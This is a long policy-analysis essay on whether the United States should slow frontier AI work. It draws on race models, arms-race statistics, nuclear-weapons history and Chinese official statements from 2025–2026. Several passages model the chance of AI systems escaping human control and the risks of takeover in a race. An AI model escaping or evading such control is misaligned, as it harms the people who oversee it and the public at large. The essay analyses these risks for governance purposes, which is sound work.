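In a short race the final prize outweighs everything earned on the way. Two safe teams expect half the prize each, and two unsafe teams get there s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − r. Everyone is better off with safety if r is above 1 − 1/s, or 33% when unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast. But a safe team wins nothing against an unsafe one, which takes the whole prize. Averaged over safe and unsafe opponents, safety pays for the individual team only if

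$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 0 > (1 - r)\,s\,\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

That requires r to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, which is close to the threshold for p only by coincidence. When the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though all the teams would gain from safety.

The copying teams are reactive rivals, and they make no difference to these thresholds in a short race, because a copier that plays safe in the first round against an unsafe opponent falls behind and loses the prize. In a long race, where steady earnings matter more than the final prize, safe and copying teams do much better. A rival's willingness to match your restraint is therefore more valuable when the end of the race is far away.

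The two-firm pacing model of Fudenberg and Koh can be compared directly with the worked example. In one of their illustrations, the firm that is slightly ahead has an expected profit of 0.345 if it races and 0.340 if it slows down while its rival never stops. Their formulas give 0.370 if the rival also slows once it has caught up. Racing against a rival that would have followed therefore loses nearly five times as much as slowing for one that wouldn't, so the leader should race only if it is more than about 83% sure that its rival won't follow. Fudenberg and Koh chose the parameters for illustration, so these numbers aren't estimates for China. But the example shows that one mistake can be this much worse than the other even when both firms care only about profit.

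### When a fixed rival is still no reason to race

If racing is more dangerous than the worked example assumed, and a system built in a race has a 40% chance of escaping control instead of 20%, the expected loss from racing is 47.5. If the US paces and China is certain to carry on anyway, the expected loss is 40 if pacing still holds the chance of an American system escaping to 10%, and 45 if that chance also doubles, to 20%. Pacing is better in both cases because being first is valuable only if you control what you have built.

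The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a different result about fixed rivals. Its main claim is that two sides can sustain a joint halt once disaster is likely enough or bad enough. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough. But in the same model, if one side builds, the other does better by building too, unless disaster is certain. This is because the model assumes that the chance of losing control is the same whether one side builds or both race to be first. The reason to doubt this assumption, given in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), is that a race leaves less time and fewer resources for alignment work.

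Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control must be before a country should pause even though its rival keeps racing. They assume that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of losing control and a winner who paused has none, and they express the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest with fairly predictable results, their formulas imply that a country will race whatever its rival does if it puts this multiple below about 1.6. It will do what its rival does if it puts the multiple between 1.6 and 8.9, and pause regardless if it puts it higher.

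The same country's strategy can therefore be fixed or reactive, depending on how much it fears losing control and whether it is ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries make the same choice, it should pause unilaterally once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.4. The country behind should do so only above about 16. Two governments that fear losing control equally could therefore act differently, with the leader pausing and the other racing. The model assumes that each country chooses once and that the harm from losing control is known, but both governments currently know much less than that.

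Fudenberg and Koh find something similar for firms. When the danger is high enough, the leader gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival that always races, because the profit from surviving longer outweighs what it loses by letting the rival narrow the gap.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race towards it makes war between the great powers more likely, along with loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Higher stakes therefore increase the harm from racing as well as the harm from losing, which weakens the argument that an enormous prize justifies a large risk even if the chance of winning is small. How the two harms compare depends on how likely racing makes those outcomes, which can't be inferred from a high value of p.

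### Safety measures that cost almost no speed

Much of what governments and companies could do for safety isn't pacing. Suppose a measure cuts the danger from a racing American system from 20% to 19%. In the worked example, the measure is worth taking even if China wouldn't change its strategy in response, unless the measure lowers America's chance of being first by more than about 1.8 percentage points. If it lowers that chance by much less, governments and companies can decide without knowing how China would react.

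Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate the loss in 2025. That year's main American safety bills called for the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test their models for dangerous abilities. Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, which run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company doing the work itself. That $25 million is at most a thousandth of the likely cost of training GPT-6, which he put at $25 billion to $75 billion.

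Employees of AI companies told Alexander that the real figure was about ten times higher, or 1%, because most of the burden lies in complexity, staff and delay. Alexander allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and ways of verifying where chips are. With a total burden of 2%, a country able to train a model ten times as large as its rival's could instead train one about 9.8 times as large. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years, so 2% is worth three to six days.

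The arithmetic is sound, but it converts everything into money, which doesn't capture the delay the employees pointed out. A company that must wait two weeks for test results before continuing loses two weeks, however little the tests cost. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted is longer than Alexander's three to six days. It is short compared with a lead of several months, but a company that repeated it for every model would lose more time.

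Small costs can also add up. Alexander considers the possibility that the estimate is ten times too low and that ten such measures follow one another. Ten successive increases of 10% would multiply the cost of training by 2.6 and use up five to ten months of the lead, as much as the slowdown Amodei proposed. Alexander replies that selling China advanced chips would shrink the American advantage far more. Even if that is true, five to ten months is not a small loss. Alexander's stronger reply is that some safety measures protect the lead, since a data centre secure enough to hold a dangerous AI also keeps out spies.

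Safety measures that don't limit the speed of research may not reduce the risk enough. In Gan's model, racing companies devote 5% of their computing power to safety research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure at the pessimistic end of the range Gan considers. Raising every company's share to 25% lowers the chance only to 53.6%, while a shared limit on the pace of research lowers it to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and much of the benefit is lost. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it may not be enough either.

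Overconfidence is also a danger. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with fairly low enmity, both states refrain from deploying their most powerful technology when the risk of disaster from each attempt is above about 20%, but deploy it at every stage when the risk is below about 17%. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore leave them in more danger overall. Audits and tests that only reveal a danger are less likely to cause this problem than techniques that partly fix it, because bad results give a company a reason to wait.

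## Starting from the record of past arms races

An analyst needs starting odds that a rival's strategy is fixed before using likelihood ratios to adjust them. One way to set those odds is to ask how often, in earlier rivalries, one side's effort depended on the other's. Forecasters call a set of past cases used this way a *reference class*. It helps to choose the class before looking at the present, because someone who starts with this week's news about China will tend to remember the past cases that fit it. For the United States and China, the obvious class is arms races, where researchers have spent decades trying to measure how rivals react to each other.

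### Richardson's model

Most of that work starts from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. He described them as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think", a remark that Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, quotes. The equation for the rival's arms is

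$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g$$

Here x is the rival's arms and y is ours, the reverse of how we used those letters for speed earlier, and a also has a new meaning. The left side is the rate at which the rival's arms grow. The reaction term k is how strongly our arms push the rival to build. The fatigue term a is how strongly the cost of the rival's existing arms slows its buildup, and g is a standing grievance or ambition that would make it arm even if we had no arms.

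The rival's arms stop changing when the right side is zero, which happens at

$$x = \frac{ky + g}{a}$$

The response slope is therefore k/a. If k = 0.2 and a = 0.4 (invented values) and we permanently cut our arms by 10, the rival's arms eventually fall by 5. If k is 0, they don't fall at all, whatever g is. With g at 1.2, the rival with k = 0.2 settles at 3 + 0.5y, just like the invented China that follows the United States.

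The equation also shows how long the response takes. If time is measured in years, this rival makes a third of its eventual cut in the first year, 70% within three years and 86% within five. An analyst who checked after one year would see a fall of about 1.6 and estimate the slope at a third of its true size.

Richardson gave the other side an equation of the same form. If the product of the two reaction terms is smaller than the product of the two fatigue terms, both countries' arms levels stabilize. If it is larger, both keep building until war or bankruptcy stops them.

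Some governments have followed rules like this openly. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two biggest navies combined. But reactions are hard to detect when nobody announces them, as Richardson's own test shows. He found that the military spending of the two European alliances grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, and took this as support for his model. Smith points out that the same growth could come from arms industries and armies lobbying at home, or from both sides arming against some third country.

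### What the statistical tests found

Later researchers asked whether a rival's spending helps predict a country's own, after accounting for what that country spent the year before. In *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980) tested this with American and Soviet spending on offensive strategic weapons, such as long-range missiles and bombers, from 1952 to 1976.

| Country | Effect of its own spending the year before | Effect of the rival's spending | Standard error of the rival's effect |
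|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.639 | −0.345 | 0.196 |
| Soviet Union | 0.933 | −0.057 | 0.059 |

In an arms race, the rival's effect should be positive. Both estimates are negative, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Allowing two to five years for a reaction gave even weaker results. Kugler and colleagues concluded that domestic pressures and the replacement of ageing weapons drove the spending, and that the two countries were "scarcely competing".

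The estimates don't support quite so strong a conclusion. The 95% range for the Soviet reaction runs from about −0.18 to +0.07. Soviet spending also carried over strongly from year to year, so even a small annual reaction would build up. If the true figure were +0.05, a permanent American increase of $1 billion would eventually raise Soviet spending by 0.05/(1 − 0.933), or about $0.75 billion. The data are therefore consistent both with the Soviet Union ignoring American spending and with it slowly matching most of a lasting increase.

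Kugler and colleagues also compared each country's effort, measured by the share of its defence spending that went to these weapons. The American share fell from about 18% in the late 1950s to 6% in the late 1960s, while the Soviet share rose from 3% in the early 1950s to more than 12%. They read these opposite trends as further evidence against a race. But the trends would have looked much the same if the Soviet Union had been catching up with the American build-up ten years late.

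Other tests on the superpowers gave conflicting results. Kugler and colleagues describe one by Ostrom, covering 1954 to 1975, in which neither an arms-race model nor a domestic-budget model predicted total defence spending better than chance. In another, Lambert found a reaction in strategic weapons that was strongest after two years. In *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, Ostrom and Marra (1986) added public opinion and a new estimate of Soviet spending to the model and found that the United States did react after all. They attributed a very substantial part of the American increases after 1978 to that reaction.

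Evidence of an arms race is more consistent for India and Pakistan than for most pairs of countries. In *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, Dunne and Smith (2007) tested for cointegration, a long-run relationship that two drifting series keep returning to. From 1962 to 1996, each extra dollar of Pakistani military spending went with about $2.50 more Indian spending. The relationship weakened when they added later years, and Smith dates the break to after 1997, about when both countries went nuclear.

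A stable relationship between two rivals' military spending doesn't show which one was reacting to the other. For 1960 to 1985, the economists Deger and Sen estimated that an extra $100 of Indian spending raised Pakistan's by $8 the next year, which implies about $21 in the long run. They found that Indian spending followed India's national income and didn't react significantly to Pakistan's. So the smaller country may have been reacting to the larger one, with little reaction in return. When Oren accounted for hostile acts as well as spending, each country responded to the other's belligerence, and the reaction to spending turned negative. *Rivalry Dynamics*, a study of 1972 to 2020, reports instead that each country's budget rises with its opponent's.

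### Why the results conflict

Shared shocks can make two countries look as if they are reacting to each other when they aren't. A border crisis or a decade of economic growth raises both military budgets at once. A test that leaves out China could also attribute to Pakistan some of the increase in India's military spending that followed its 1962 defeat by China.

Domestic budget politics can have the opposite effect and hide a real reaction. Ministries usually start from last year's budget and argue over small changes, so last year's figure predicts this year's very well, and adding the rival's spending barely improves the prediction. But the budget may have originally reached its level because the government feared the rival twenty years earlier.

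Delays make this worse, since a missile can take most of a decade to design and deploy. A government may also react to what it expects its rival to do, before the rival does it. McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, found evidence that such expectations linked American and Soviet policy. Each country's military spending moved in cycles after a shock, but the American cycle was shorter, so the two were often out of step.

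The Soviet figures were also poor. Moscow kept its spending secret, so American analysts estimated what the same weapons would have cost to build in the United States. When the CIA revised its estimates, Shishko (1977), in *Defense budget interactions revisited*, re-ran an existing model of American, Soviet and Chinese budgets by two methods and found neither useful for choosing a US strategy. Washington could react only to what it believed Moscow was spending, so even a test that used the true figures might miss an American reaction.

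Totals can also hide competition over particular weapons. In *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis* (1992), Aboughoushe found that the superpowers reacted to each other's submarine-launched warheads between 1972 and 1987, and to each other's warheads on land-based missiles between 1960 and 1971, though unequally. He found no reaction in total warheads. This suggests that after an American AI slowdown, China's overall technology budget might hold steady even if its largest training runs shrank.

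Smith warns that researchers have so many measures, periods and methods to choose from that they can keep searching until they find a model that confirms what they already believed. He reports that most surveys of this work find only limited evidence of stable reactions, which falls short of showing that rivals don't react.

### Wohlstetter and the action-reaction thesis

Policymakers were debating the same question. In a speech on 18 September 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that a nuclear build-up by either superpower would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever the two sides intended. Opponents of missile defences and multiple-warhead missiles adopted this *action-reaction* thesis because it implied that new American weapons would only lead to new Soviet ones.

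The strategist Albert Wohlstetter called the action-reaction theory of arms races a "portentous tautology" in 1974, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). He showed that American spending on nuclear weapons had risen for some years and then fallen, which is hard to reconcile with a spiral. He also showed that for much of the 1960s American officials had forecast fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviets later built, so exaggerated fear could hardly have driven the American buildup.

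Paul Warnke, later President Carter's arms-control director, replied in the essay "Apes on a Treadmill". He thought that weapons bought to strengthen America's bargaining position would bring only a comparable Soviet response. Kugler and colleagues agreed with Wohlstetter that there was no race, but thought his test inadequate because his series was short enough that the decline could be part of a longer cycle, and he had no Soviet spending figures to compare it with. His result is also hard to use in support of premise 4. Falling American spending during a Soviet build-up suggests that the United States wasn't matching the Soviet Union, but it doesn't show whether the Soviet Union was matching the United States.

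The best-known sentence in this debate came from Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". He meant that Soviet spending hadn't responded to American restraint. But the sentence would also be true if a rival responded to American cuts by building half as much, and advocates who quote it seldom give the amounts.

Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) quote Brown in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, the fullest recent case against the thesis. They reviewed the main changes in American nuclear policy since the late 1960s and found virtually no evidence that others matched American restraint. But they argue mainly against the claim that the United States led the arms race, and they accept that the two sides' programmes interacted. They also describe cases in which Soviet action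 followed American inaction. If the inaction caused the action, the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States by exploiting an opening.

### Germany, the missile gap and the hydrogen bomb

Annual budget statistics provide little evidence about a government's individual decisions on how fast to arm. Beliefs about a rival strongly influenced three American decisions about nuclear weapons.

American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get there first. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German programme was far behind. German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale effort. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once he learned that there was no German bomb, but no other scientist is known to have left for that reason. The United States tested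 its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

Germany was probably close to a fixed rival, since its officials knew almost nothing about the American programme. The Americans misjudged how fast the German programme was moving, but discovering this did not change the pace of their own. By then they had a war with Japan to finish, a future rivalry with the Soviet Union to think about, and a nearly complete bomb. In Richardson's terms, the German y had dropped almost to zero, but the American g was enough to keep the project going.

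The "missile gap" followed a similar course. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. Kennedy had already accelerated the American missile programmes, and the country went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In December 1962, more than a year after the gap had disappeared, McNamara advised Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it", as Arms Control Wonk recounts. The Soviet Union then built quickly, and by about 1970 it had more land-based missiles than the United States. It may have been responding to the Minutemen, or it may have wanted parity anyway after backing down in the Cuban missile crisis.

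The hydrogen bomb is the closest case to the present question, because some of the people involved proposed restraint and others answered that the rival would go ahead anyway. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, surprised Washington. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Navy had expected a Soviet bomb in 1965, the Army in 1960, and the Air Force by 1952. A scientific committee under Robert Oppenheimer then unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, or "Super".

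In January 1950 the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for Moscow. A few days later, according to Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*, President Truman's three-man special committee discussed whether Fuchs had given the Russians a head start. Two members favoured full speed on the H-bomb, and Truman agreed the same afternoon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) says it is unclear whether the Fuchs case affected that decision, but that it definitely influenced the order six weeks later for an all-out programme.

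Historians still dispute whether Soviet work depended on Truman's choice. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed". He noted that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and exploited it. Soviet physicists had been studying the weapon since the 1940s, before Truman gave any order. The historian David Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Russian sources on the period are now extensive, so a shortage of documents isn't the main reason the dispute continues. The documents can show what Stalin did, but not how he would have responded to an offer of restraint, because he never received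 one.

Soviet work would probably have continued after a unilateral American halt. It is much less certain that it would have continued after a proposal for a mutual test ban. Soviet work may also have depended somewhat on American work, since historians disagree about whether Soviet physicists learned anything from the fallout of the first large American test in November 1952.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York calculated how far behind the United States would have fallen if it had started its crash programme only after detecting the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953. At its actual pace, it would have had its own large hydrogen bomb by April 1956, and York thought it would probably have gone faster. The Soviet Union tested its first comparable design in November 1955. So even if Soviet strategy did not depend on what the United States did, the mistake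 of waiting would have put the United States about five months behind, at a time when it already had a large stock of atomic bombs.

### A range of starting estimates

The closest thing to a base rate comes from Majeski and Jones's *Arms Race Modeling* (1981), which tested twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in arms races. In a majority of pairs, each country's spending was independent of the other's. A majority of twelve is at least seven, or 58%, but that share isn't the probability that a rival's strategy is fixed, because the tests are sometimes wrong.

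Suppose a test correctly finds independence in 90% of fixed pairs and wrongly finds it in 40% of reactive pairs, because delays and bad data hide the reaction (both figures are invented). If p is the true share of fixed pairs, the tests should find independence in a share of

$$0.9p + 0.4(1 - p)$$

Setting this equal to 7/12 gives a p of about 0.37. If the tests miss only 20% of reactive pairs, p is about 0.55. If nine of the twelve pairs were independent, the two values would be 0.70 and 0.79. A starting probability between about 35% and 80% is therefore defensible. Almost all of that range is below the earlier worked example's threshold of 0.78, so someone who accepted that example's invented figures would begin by favouring pacing. With the lower threshold of 0.62, which allowed for the possibility that China would exploit an opening, the record alone isn't enough to decide.

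A broader reference class points towards the upper half of the range. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, examined 136 countries from 1988 to 2003 and found that rivals' military spending had a small and statistically insignificant effect on a country's own. The Manhattan Project and the missile gap also suggest that a programme is hard to slow once it has momentum, even when the threat that started it has gone. However, both cases are American. They should make a Chinese analyst more confident that US strategy is fixed, but they are weaker evidence for an American analyst judging China.

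AI also differs from missiles in ways that could change the estimate. Unlike missiles, AI has commercial customers, and their demand would continue even if a rival slowed down. This demand mainly raises g, but it could also lower k if companies plan around their customers and pay little attention to foreign governments. On the other hand, private developers watch competitors closely and can react within months, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1. AI may also endanger the country that builds it in a way that an unused missile doesn't, so a government might have more reason to join in mutual restraint than the Soviet Union did in 1950.

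The military record is an even weaker guide for two rival AI companies. A company can run out of money or lose its staff to its competitor, and a government can impose the same limit on both. An analyst would do better to start from industries where one firm delayed a dangerous product and its competitors had to decide whether to wait, and to use the arms-race figures only after finding no such cases.

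## Reading what the rival says

Once an analyst has starting odds, the easiest evidence to collect is what the rival says about slowing down. Both governments and several companies said a lot about this in the autumn of 2026, but most of those statements should change the odds only slightly.

### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* means statements that carry no penalty for the speaker if they are false. A Chinese official who announces that China will never slow down faces no penalty if China slows down a year later. A fixed rival would make this announcement because it is true, but a reactive rival has reasons to make it too. If it wants something in return for restraint, such as looser export controls, admitting that it would gladly slow down anyway would weaken its bargaining position. Its leaders may not want people at home to think they are giving in to foreign pressure, or they may hope to convince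 Washington that it can't win by speeding up.

Friendly statements have the same weakness. A rival that plans to exploit an American slowdown would gain by promising to match it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fixed China has a 90% chance of publicly ruling out a slowdown and a reactive China has a 75% chance, and that either would otherwise say it would slow down if others did. Ruling it out then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which would raise an analyst's confidence that China is fixed from 50% to about 55%. The friendlier statement has a ratio of 0.4, which would lower that confidence from 50% to about 29%. The friendlier statement is less expected and more informative, but only if a fixed China seldom makes it falsely. If a fixed China also made it 25% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the statement would not change the analyst's confidence.

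Repeated statements add little evidence when they come from the same source. If an analyst starts at 50% and multiplies the odds by 1.2 each time a Chinese spokesperson rules out slowing down, five spokespeople raise the estimate to 71%. But if all five are repeating one agreed line, the last four add almost nothing, and the estimate should be about 55%, the same as after the first.

Cheap talk, meaning statements that affect the speaker only through the listener's reaction, can still be informative when the two sides want the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, showed that such statements can convey more the closer the two sides' interests are. Both governments would want to know quickly if an AI system had escaped from a laboratory and was attacking computers, so each has some reason to believe the other's warnings.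 But each would like the other to slow down more than it does itself, so their statements about speed deserve less trust.

### Questions to ask about a statement

The first thing to check is the speaker's authority. In China, the most authoritative texts come from the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, and the State Council, the government's cabinet. Ministry spokespeople pass on positions that others have usually set. Professors and newspaper commentators can't commit the government to anything, though officials sometimes use them to explain a policy or try out an idea.

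A statement's audience matters because a government that gives its own ministries and provinces false goals will get the wrong things built. It risks much less by misleading foreign diplomats about its intentions.

The next step is to check whether the statement includes a condition. "We will not slow down" leaves open what the speaker would do after a verified American slowdown, while "we will not slow down even if you do" means the speaker would continue anyway. When the speaker states no condition, the reason given may imply one. If a government refuses to slow down because its rival would catch up, and means it, that reason disappears once the rival stops, whereas a government that refuses because AI raises living standards would still have its reason.

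The last thing to check is whether budgets or rules followed the rival's statements. In spring 2023, the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能, a phrase that can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". According to ChinaTalk, the industry ministry then made it a focus of a funding round, but the projects aimed at data centres of only 1,024 chips, and the same round covered the metaverse. China's talk of keeping AI under control had more visible effects. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but had to wait months for new regulations and a licence before releasing it to the public. Those rules restrict the release of models but not their training.

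### What China's plans commit it to

China's State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. In July 2025, the government presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai, and a month later the State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus", a programme to use AI across the economy. The current five-year plan covers 2026 to 2030. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, its target industries include "embodied AI", meaning robots, self-driving cars and other machines that act in the physical world.

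| Document | Main audience | Goal | Would an American slowdown bear on the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | Ministries, provinces, research institutes | To be the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 | Yes, first place would be easier to reach |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Foreign governments | Cooperation on safety, standards and access to AI | Perhaps, by making joint rules easier to agree |
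| "AI Plus" opinions, 2025 | Ministries, provinces, companies | AI agents and devices in use across 70% of their market by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | Hardly |
| Five-year plan, 2026–2030 | The whole state | Embodied AI as a target industry, among much else | Hardly |

The 2017 goal is a rank, so it gives Beijing a reason to pay attention to how fast the United States moves. But it doesn't show how Beijing would react. If the United States slowed down, China could relax because reaching first place would take less effort, or speed up because first place would be within reach.

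China's targets for adopting AI depend much less on what others do. China would keep putting AI into factories whatever American laboratories did about their largest training runs. The response slope for adoption is therefore probably close to zero, but we can't infer much from that about the slope for the training runs that worry Amodei.

None of these goals comes with an offer to slow down if another country does. The lack of an offer is weak evidence that the strategy is fixed, because governments seldom publish what they would accept in a negotiation. The White House made no such offer in its AI Action Plan either.

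### Applications or general AI

Analysts disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build general AI. Brookings argues that Chinese companies are racing mainly for efficiency, adoption and integration into physical products, partly because they lack chips and partly because of government policy. For evidence of that policy, it cites AI Plus, a related initiative for manufacturing, and the place of embodied AI in the five-year plan. It acknowledges exceptions among founders, such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng.

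In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a dialogue between a believer and a skeptic, and judged that the skeptic had the better case on government policy. The skeptic noted that a few months after the Politburo used the ambiguous phrase, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily explained it as AI that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialised AI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had also promised that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer answered that Ding was being diplomatic to avoid alarming Americans, which is a fair objection to any such statement.

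Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the opposite case. The 2017 plan's research agenda already included mathematical models and theory for general AI. In 2020, the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must seize the opportunity in AI and win the advantage.

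These documents show that the Chinese state funds research on general AI, but they are weaker evidence of how central general AI is to its strategy. Jamestown infers that Xi had this goal in mind in a 2018 speech, though he didn't use the term there. Jamestown also treats AI Plus as a commitment to general AI, although the passages it quotes are about agents, scientific models and AI-run businesses.

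CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a position between the two. It says China leads in applying AI and is also pursuing general AI by several routes, including large language models, systems modelled on the brain, and embodied AI. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of general AI, because a machine that acts in the world can keep learning from it. If they are right, the robots that Brookings counts as applications are also part of the search for general AI, and readers can't tell from the five-year plan which of the two views is correct.

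CSET's reading fits the documents best. Analysts still disagree about how urgent general AI is to China's leaders, and spending is a better guide to that than the documents' wording.

The answer wouldn't settle premise 4, because China's strategy could be fixed or reactive either way. If Beijing cares mostly about applications, it could give up the largest training runs without losing much, and might ask for little in return. If it wants general AI for the power it would bring, it would demand more in return for restraint. But it would also have more to fear from American general AI, and so more to gain from a limit on both countries.

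### Beijing's replies in the autumn of 2026

China's commerce ministry answered Amodei's September essay within two days. It called the essay more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI", according to a Global Times report that Stan cites. The ministry deals with trade, and Amodei had combined his plan with a request for tighter chip controls. China would object to those controls whether it would match an American slowdown or ignore one, so the reply has a likelihood ratio close to one and is almost no evidence of which it would do.

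On the same day, 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for the open development of AI for everyone (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The Fortune article *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) cited this remark as evidence that Xi had rejected a slowdown. But the remark is a complaint about how Americans were arguing, and it doesn't mention what China would do if the United States slowed down.

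In the same article, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said much more plainly that China doesn't need American permission to "accelerate or decelerate its AI investments" and that Xi will pursue his own agenda. If he is right, the slope is about zero. But he is an outside analyst, so his remark is an informed forecast and not a Chinese commitment. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA thought that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models but that any agreement was a long way off.

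That week Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called for more government oversight of AI because it threatened the Communist Party's control. He has a lot of authority, and his worry gives China a reason to hold back some kinds of AI. But that reason would be just as strong whether America raced or stopped, so his statement is evidence that China will move more slowly, not that it will respond more to what America does.

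#### The September summit

China and the US discussed AI before their leaders met. On 24 September, a commerce ministry spokesperson announced that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi was then in Washington for a state visit, at the end of which the two sides agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

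Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called the first arrangement the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November". China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout and promised it "in November". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced that both sides would use Trump's term. The Chinese text doesn't use it, although this was one of the few agreed points that outsiders could check on the day. Berkowitz also noted that nobody had explained which incidents would call for a warning or what the warning would contain.

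CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, and the agreement is weak evidence about whether China's pace depends on America's. Even if China were determined to keep its pace whatever America did, it would still want to hear about a dangerous American accident. The summit does count against the broader claim that Beijing won't make any arrangement with Washington about AI, because Beijing agreed to one on incidents, where both can gain without slowing down.

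玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a fuller idea of what Beijing might want next. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it wrote on 2 October that the November talks could define which risks count as major and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They could also set which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. The last item is the most interesting, because a penalty for not reporting would make a promise to report more credible. The account cited people involved on the Chinese side, but its article isn't an official negotiating document. None of its proposals would limit the pace of development.

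#### Whether the dialogue has met

Whether the November meeting is the AI dialogue's first depends on whether the September session counts. That session took place within the trade talks, before the leaders had created the dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called the November meeting the "next round", which treats the September session as part of the same series. On 8 October, a reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

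On 10 November Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the report doesn't mention a session of the dialogue. Five days later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for November. So the leaders had discussed AI, but a separate November round remained unconfirmed.

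Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account includes Xi's general remark about human control but no military pledge. When only one side describes an agreement, an analyst should give it less weight until the other side confirms it. Even if both leaders meant it, the pledge concerns the use of AI, not its development. Bessent himself said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

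#### The Hong Kong forum

On 30 November, Amodei and Altman published essays saying that their companies had slowed some of their work. Two days later, senior Chinese advisers discussed slowing AI work at a forum in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the South China Morning Post's report on the forum.

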